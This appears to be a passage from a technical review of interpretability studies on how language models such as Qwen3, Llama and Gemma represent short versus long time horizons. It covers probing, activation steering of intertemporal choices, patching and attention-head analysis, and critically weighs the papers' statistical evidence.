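*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, a 2026 study by Michal Mráz and Justin Shenk, provides stronger evidence that steering can change choices. They built a direction in the same way for Qwen3-32B, a 64-layer model, but trained it on options with explicit time words. Used as a probe, the direction was 96% accurate on new options with explicit time words and 77% accurate on options without them.

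At layer 44, the unsteered model chose the long-term option on 76.8% of the explicit test questions. The strongest negative steering lowered this to 33.7%, and the strongest positive steering raised it to 93.1%. Random vectors of the same length, perpendicular to the trained direction, changed the rate by at most 5.6 percentage points. The effect therefore depends on the added vector's direction and not only on its size. The vector was still large, at 36% to 63% of the residual stream's length at full strength, depending on the layer.

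Mráz and Shenk then tested the same direction on a different task, a choice between money now and more money later. For each delay, they estimated how many times larger the later sum had to be before the model was indifferent. In the choice model, an agent is indifferent between *x* now and *y* after a delay *t* when *x* = λ(*t*)*y*, if immediate rewards have a weight of 1. The indifference multiplier is then

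$$m^*(t) = \frac{y}{x} = \frac{1}{\lambda(t)}$$

so the experiment measures how steering changes λ. They tested multipliers from 1 to 100 and averaged the model's choices on a logarithmic scale. A model that took the immediate money over half of that scale would have a multiplier of 10.

| Steering at layer 40 | Average multiplier | Implied λ | Chose the later sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the short term | 8.34 | 0.12 | 36.3% |
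| None | 2.67 | 0.37 | 54.7% |
| Towards the long term | 1.12 | 0.89 | 80.4% |

The effect was largest for long delays. For a ten-year delay, the multiplier was more than 56 times higher with negative steering than with positive. The training examples contained no choices of this form, so the direction must affect more than the wording or format of those examples.

It may still combine several properties. Mráz and Shenk note that long-term answers in their training data are often more abstract and preventive, while short-term answers are more urgent and reactive. They also didn't compare steering with telling the model to think about the long term. On a benchmark of multi-day travel plans, moderate long-term steering helped the plans pass more common-sense checks, but very strong steering made them worse.

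### Why steering does not reveal a circuit

Steering can change a preference without identifying any of the components that normally produce it. Suppose three heads in layer 15 write a signal about time into the residual stream and an MLP layer near the end of the model reads it. Adding the same signal at layer 24, 32 or 44 would change the answer, although none of those layers computes or uses the signal. In Qwen3-32B, steering had an effect at all seven layers tested, from 24 to 48, which is consistent with this example. Mráz and Shenk accordingly say that their measurements do not by themselves identify a complete circuit.

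The added vector also supplies a long-term signal that the model would otherwise have to infer from the text. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence of how the model would recognise that becoming a top chef takes years, which an account of a time-scale circuit would have to explain. A large enough vector might even activate a pathway that the model rarely uses on ordinary prompts.

Researchers could start a circuit search from a steering direction. They would measure which heads and MLP neurons write along it in the unsteered model, then remove those contributions and check whether the model's choices change. The two steps may not identify the same components, since Gupta and Shenk found almost no overlap between the heads that represent time horizon most strongly and those that control it.

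## Time horizon in seven language models

The comparison between heads that represent time horizon and heads that control it comes from Gupta and Shenk's *Time in the Residual Stream*. The paper studied four Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-12B, which range from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. It found that the difference between short and long horizons can be read from nearly every layer of all seven models. Its evidence about which components use that information is much weaker, and it did not find a circuit.

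### Stated and implied horizons

Qwen3-32B wrote the sentences to a template, covering personal finance, health, careers, software and geopolitics. In the explicit set, the short-horizon and long-horizon sentences in a pair usually differ only in a time phrase, as in "The household should allocate funds to emergency savings this afternoon" and the same sentence ending "in five years". Nearly all these phrases come from a list of 13. After removing duplicates, Gupta and Shenk had 7,469 explicit pairs.

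The 6,397 implicit pairs are closer to the lunch and retirement sentences, because the horizon has to be inferred from the activity. For example, the household is either "covering seasonal utility costs" or "developing a tax-optimized estate plan". The template required activities that take less than a week or more than a year, and prohibited a long list of time words.

The implicit sentences don't completely isolate time. "Seasonal" is a word about time, and one of the template's sample sentences contains the banned word "month". The template also includes instructions for Qwen3-32B to contrast cash management with capital formation, and incident response with system design. A probe could therefore learn to separate routine work from ambitious projects without representing how long either takes.

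A third set has ten versions of each sentence, with horizons from "tomorrow" to "in five hundred years". The sentences describe someone waiting for an event, so they vary the time until the event, not its duration. Some versions with long horizons are absurd, such as a family awaiting a child who will be born in five centuries, so a direction that seems to track horizon could partly track implausibility.

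Before examining the activations, the researchers showed each model two worked examples, then asked it to label the sentences as short or long. Six of the models correctly labelled 86% to 95% of the explicit sentences and 70% to 89% of the implicit ones. Pythia-12B correctly labelled 63% of the explicit sentences and 70% of the implicit ones.

### Readable in almost every layer

Linear probes did better than the models. At the best layer, they separated short-horizon from long-horizon sentences with 98.8% to 99.5% accuracy, depending on the model and the type of sentence. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50%, as did projections onto random directions. The activations therefore differ between the two groups, but the difference may not be about time, because a probe can get nearly all the explicit sentences right by detecting 13 phrases.

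A probe read the explicit time horizon from Pythia-12B's activations with 99.0% accuracy, although the model itself gave the right label only 63% of the time. The model may not have been able to follow the labelling task, but either way it did not turn the information the probe could read into reliable answers.

Explicit horizons were most readable at an earlier layer than implicit ones in all seven models. In Gemma 2 2B, the best layer was layer 1 of 26 for explicit sentences and more than a third of the way through the network for implicit ones. Gupta and Shenk explain that a model can detect a time phrase at once but has to infer how long an activity takes.

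The position of the best layer is weak evidence for this explanation. Accuracy averaged over all layers was about 97% or higher, so the best layer beat an ordinary one by only a point or two. Better evidence comes from a measure of how little the short and long groups overlap along the probe's direction. This measure was close to its maximum of 0.69 at almost every layer for explicit sentences. For implicit sentences, it began between 0.48 and 0.59 and did not get close to the maximum until the middle of the network.

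If explicit and implicit sentences share a representation of horizon, a probe trained on one set should work on the other. *Time in the Residual Stream* does not report this test. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* reports that, in Qwen3-32B, probes trained on options with time words worked fairly well on options without them. However, the probes may also have detected other differences between long-term and short-term options.

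### A logarithmic scale or just the right order

The ten-level sentences test whether models represent horizon as a graded quantity. For each level, Gupta and Shenk averaged the activations and measured where the average fell along the probe's short-to-long direction. They then fitted the positions with a logarithmic line:

$$\text{position} = a \log(\text{days}) + b$$

R-squared, averaged over layers, ranged from 0.905 in Pythia-12B to 0.954 in Qwen3-14B, so the line explains more than 90% of the variation in position. The probes were trained only to separate short from long, and their labels did not require them to place fifty years beyond five. The models therefore appear to represent more than a two-way distinction.

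A logarithmic representation would resemble the Weber–Fechner law in psychology, under which perceived intensity grows with the logarithm of a stimulus. However, the researchers chose levels that are almost evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

| Rank | Phrase | Days | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tomorrow | 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | next week | 7 | 0.85 |
| 3 | next month | 30 | 1.48 |
| 4 | in six months | 182 | 2.26 |
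| 5 | next year | 365 | 2.56 |
| 6 | in five years | 1,825 | 3.26 |
| 7 | in a decade | 3,650 | 3.56 |
| 8 | in fifty years | 18,250 | 4.26 |
| 9 | in a century | 36,500 | 4.56 |
| 10 | in five hundred years | 182,500 | 5.26 |

A phrase's rank alone predicts the logarithm of its duration with an R-squared of about 0.99. A model that spaced the ten phrases equally in the right order, with no information about how long each period is, would therefore fit the logarithmic line better than any of the seven models did.

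Gupta and Shenk compared the two possibilities with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Both lines have two parameters, so with ten points the difference depends only on their squared errors:

$$\Delta\text{AIC} = 10 \ln \frac{\text{squared error of the rank line}}{\text{squared error of the logarithmic line}}$$

The difference favoured the logarithmic line by 2.6 to 4.8, so the rank line's squared error was about 30% to 60% larger. The paper treats any difference between −6 and 6 as inconclusive, yet it concludes that the models encode magnitude and not merely order, partly because the logarithmic line fit better in 97.4% of layers. The 97.4% figure is less convincing than it appears, because every layer processed the same sentences and passes most of its residual stream on to the next.

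Two more flexible curves had better AIC scores than the logarithmic line by more than the paper's threshold. The margin was 10.7 to 19.6 for a line with one bend and 7.9 to 13.0 for an S-shaped curve. The researchers set these results aside because both curves mainly add a levelling-off at very long horizons to the logarithmic pattern. AIC also tends to favour complicated curves when there are only ten points, so these comparisons don't establish the shape either.

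A more unevenly spaced set of horizons would show whether the model encodes magnitude or only order. If the set included three days, four days and ten years, a model that encoded only order would space them equally. If the model encoded duration on a logarithmic scale, the step from four days to ten years would be more than 20 times as large as the step from three days to four.

### Other evidence for a logarithmic scale

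In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) found a similar pattern for 19 durations from one second to one year. In the later half of the layers in both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the distances between activations matched differences in the logarithm of duration better than differences in duration itself. For some layers, a power law fitted even better. The comparison did not include rank, and Cacioli notes that any smooth compression would give similar results.

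Both models performed at chance, with accuracies of 47% and 48%, when asked which of two durations was longer, possibly because their representations depended on units. Different durations in the same unit had more similar activations than equal durations in different units, such as 120 seconds and two minutes. If so, part of the apparent time scale could be an ordering of unit words, from seconds to years. The same could be true of the ten phrases from "tomorrow" to "in five hundred years". Researchers could check by adding phrases such as "in sixty months", which should fall in the same place as "in five years" if the scale reflects duration.

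Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate the similarity of calendar years from 1525 to 2524. The larger models treated years as more alike the further they were from about 2025, again roughly logarithmically. Gupta and Shenk say their study differs from this one because it measured duration instead of points in time. But "in a decade" also locates an event relative to the present, so their ten-level data may be closer to the earlier study than to a test of how long activities last.

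The straight line also describes only one direction in the activations. The researchers traced a path through the ten averages in ten dimensions and found that it was 3.3 to 4.8 times as long as the straight line between its ends, even in the middle third of the layers. The appendix's figures contradict the main text's claim that the path becomes almost straight there. The models may therefore order the phrases along one direction while representing many other differences between them.

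### Moving one direction at a time

To test whether the horizon affects the output, Gupta and Shenk patched activations from a long-horizon sentence into a short-horizon one. In full patching, they replaced the entire residual stream at one layer. In directional patching, they changed only its position along a horizon direction:

$$x_S \;\to\; x_S + \hat d\,\hat d^\top (x_L - x_S)$$

Here $x_S$ and $x_L$ are the activations for the short and long sentences, and the unit vector $\hat d$ points from the average short activation to the average long one. The product $\hat d^\top (x_L - x_S)$ is the distance between the two activations along that direction. Suppose each activation has only two numbers and $\hat d$ is (1, 0). If the short activation is (1, 4) and the long one is (5, −2), the patched activation is (5, 4). The patch changes the horizon component from 1 to 5 and leaves the perpendicular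 component at 4.

The ratio of the directional effect to the full effect shows how much of the difference between the sentences can be reproduced with one direction. In Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-12B, this share fell steadily with depth. The other models had no common trend, and in Qwen3-8B the share rose with depth for explicit sentences. The researchers don't compare these effects with the effect of moving the activations equally far in a random direction, so it is hard to tell how much of the change in output is specific to the time horizon.

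Full patching had an ordinary effect on Llama-3.1-8B, but directional patching changed its predictions by only about 10⁻⁸ on a measure where the other models scored between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹. Gupta and Shenk suggest that either Llama uses a very different direction or the run contained an error, and they say the run should be repeated. An error seems more likely, because the effect was close to zero at every layer, and almost any sizeable change to the residual stream in the last layers should move the output a little.

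Steering explicit short-horizon activations all the way towards long-horizon ones raised the median probability of "long" from 1.7% to 100%. That probability came from a probe on the final layer, not from anything the model wrote or chose. The experiment shows that the change persists through the remaining layers, but not that the model acts on a longer horizon.

### Components above a threshold

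Gupta and Shenk next patched each attention head and MLP layer separately. They counted a component as part of the "circuit" if patching it lowered a normalised fidelity score by at least 0.01. The last column of the table gives the overlap between the explicit and implicit sets as a Jaccard index.

| Model | MLP layers included | Heads included | Explicit–implicit overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82% | 9.8% | 0.82 |
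| Qwen3-4B | 89% | 6.6% | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86% | 4.6% | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72% | 2.9% | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 5.6% | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 19% | 16.8% | 0.71 |
| Pythia-12B | 100% | 26.8% | 0.38 |

The paper calls this procedure ACDC but acknowledges that it applies a threshold to single components and does not search for a circuit. The ACDC algorithm of Conmy and colleagues removes connections one at a time and tests each removal in the remaining subgraph. If either of two heads could supply the horizon, patching them individually would leave both below the threshold, but ACDC would keep one. The thresholded set can therefore miss a whole step of the computation, and the researchers did not ablate everything else to check whether the set works on its own.

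They interpret the percentages as evidence that MLP layers carry the signal and attention heads "decorate it". The comparison is uneven because each layer has one MLP but many heads. If 32 heads in a layer each lowered the score by 0.005, none would pass the threshold, although their combined effect could reach 0.16. This may be why attention seems minor here in Qwen3-4B, while Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that patching the whole attention output of layer 24 had the largest effect on choices in a version of the same model.

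The number of components also provides little evidence about whether larger models have more compact circuits. The included share falls from 14.1% of all components in Qwen3-1.7B to 4.6% in Qwen3-14B, but the larger model has far more heads. The sets contain about 67 components in the smallest Qwen model and 75 in the largest, with higher counts in the models between them.

The overlap between explicit and implicit sentences is the result that most supports a shared mechanism. The inclusion of nearly all the MLP layers doesn't fully explain it. In Qwen3-4B, about 76 of the 108 components in the explicit set are heads. If the implicit set is about the same size, an overlap of 0.82 requires the two sets to share at least 65 heads. Many of the heads that respond to a change of time phrase would then also respond to a change of activity.

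But the model might need these heads for almost any sentence. In six models, the overlap for horizon is higher than the average of 0.56 that Li and Subramani found between different tasks, but the two studies used different methods. Gupta and Shenk also did not patch sentences that differ in an unrelated property such as politeness, and without that comparison the overlap is only suggestive.

### The heads that encode horizon and the heads that matter

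For each head, Gupta and Shenk measured how well a probe could read the horizon from its output and how much patching or ablating it changed the model's output. They then compared the ten heads with the highest probe accuracy and the ten with the largest patching effect. The paper reports the overlap as a ratio, which corresponds to these numbers of shared heads:

| Model | Shared heads, explicit | Shared heads, implicit | Expected by chance |
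|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-12B | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The paper concludes that the attention heads that encode the time horizon are not the ones that use it, and that the evidence does not support a small set of specialist heads that do both. This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the circuit hypothesis, in which a few heads detect the time scale and pass it on. A researcher who used probes to look for those heads would nearly always pick the wrong ones.

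The data don't fully support the conclusion about separate heads. Each model has hundreds of heads, so two unrelated top tens would usually share none. For explicit sentences, the top tens for probe accuracy and patching effect shared one head in total across the seven models, about as many as expected by chance. For implicit sentences they shared seven, compared with about one expected by chance. This is weak evidence of some connection between encoding and use when the model has to infer the horizon, because the numbers are small and both rankings may simply favour the same layers. Across all heads, probe accuracy and patching effect were weakly but positively correlated in every model, from 0.04 to 0.31.

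Nearly all heads encode the horizon. The median probe accuracy for a single head was between 93% and 98%, so the top ten differ only slightly from hundreds of others. A head that strongly affects the output could have a probe accuracy of 95% and still rank far below the top ten. The results show that probe accuracy is a poor guide to a head's importance, but the important heads may still contain information about time.

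The two measures of a head's importance, patching and ablation, are also inconsistent with each other. The correlation between their effects was 0.56 in Qwen3-1.7B, 0.23 in Qwen3-14B and −0.12 in Pythia-12B. If two measures of use correlate this weakly, neither is likely to correlate strongly with encoding.

Similar splits appear for other properties, including the calendar dates discussed earlier. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations, such as opposites and cause and effect, in four Llama and Qwen models. They looked for heads whose output was similar across prompts involving the same relation, whether the prompt was an English list, a list in another language or a multiple-choice question. At most four of the top 20 such heads were also among the 20 with the largest patching effect.

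The heads that encoded a relation consistently could still influence the model's answers. When Opiełka and colleagues added these heads' combined output to Llama-3.1-70B, the model became more likely to give the opposite of "salty", even when the output came from multiple-choice prompts. Adding the output of the high-effect heads from the same prompts mostly made the model write an opening bracket. The high-effect heads therefore carried much of the answer's format, and the consistent heads carried the relation itself. The same method could test whether any heads represent a horizon of decades in the same way across advice, classification and choices between rewards.

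Cacioli tested number comparisons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by moving activations along a magnitude direction. At layer 5, this affected comparisons about four times as much as moving them along random directions, but at layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the ratio was only 1.2. Even at layer 5 the average change was under three percentage points, and later layers might use magnitude in a way that one direction can't capture.

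### Redundancy and MLP computation

Redundancy could explain much of the gap between encoding and use. If most heads carry some information about the horizon, removing the best one will have little measured effect because many others remain. Gupta and Shenk suggest that larger models spread the effect over more heads.

Compensation may lower the measured effect further. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that components which seem to compensate for an ablation were often opposing the ablated signal all along. They describe the contribution of a later component *r* as

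$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where λ is 1 when the earlier signal is intact, 0 when it is absent and −1 when it is reversed. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference and a counterweight has an own contribution of 0 and a γ of −1. The counterweight subtracts 1 while the head is working and nothing once its signal is gone, so ablating the head lowers the logit difference by 2 instead of 3. On a task of judging statements true or false, Ahmad and colleagues found that 68 of 81 candidate components responded reliably to the earlier signal, 52 of them as counterweights.

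Counterweights would make horizon-encoding heads look less important than they are, but would hide them completely only if they cancelled the whole signal. Redundancy is the more likely reason for effects close to zero. Researchers could test it by ablating the ten best-encoding heads together, then the best fifty, and comparing the damage with that from ablating random groups of the same size in the same layers. The damage should grow sharply once few copies remain if the encoding heads are redundant, and stay close to that from the random groups if the model doesn't use them.

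It is also possible that MLP layers compute the horizon and heads only move information. In the sentence about the estate plan, early heads could bring the words together, and an MLP layer could infer that such a plan covers many years. Later heads would then read the result from the residual stream and copy it. The early heads, which encode the words, would matter a great deal, and the later heads would add little despite encoding the horizon well. This would produce the split that Gupta and Shenk observed, and it fits the large share of MLP layers in their thresholded sets.

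A set that includes most of a model's MLP layers is too broad to confirm this account, but a few neurons within those layers could still be specific to time. In the true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues found that one neuron in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and two in each of three other models, accounted for slightly more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. A comparable search for time-scale neurons would have to ask the model a question whose answer depends on the time horizon, such as whether an activity takes more than a year. The experiments in *Time in the Residual Stream* instead measured how much a model's output changed between two sentences, so they could have missed a neuron that matters only when the model judges a length of time.
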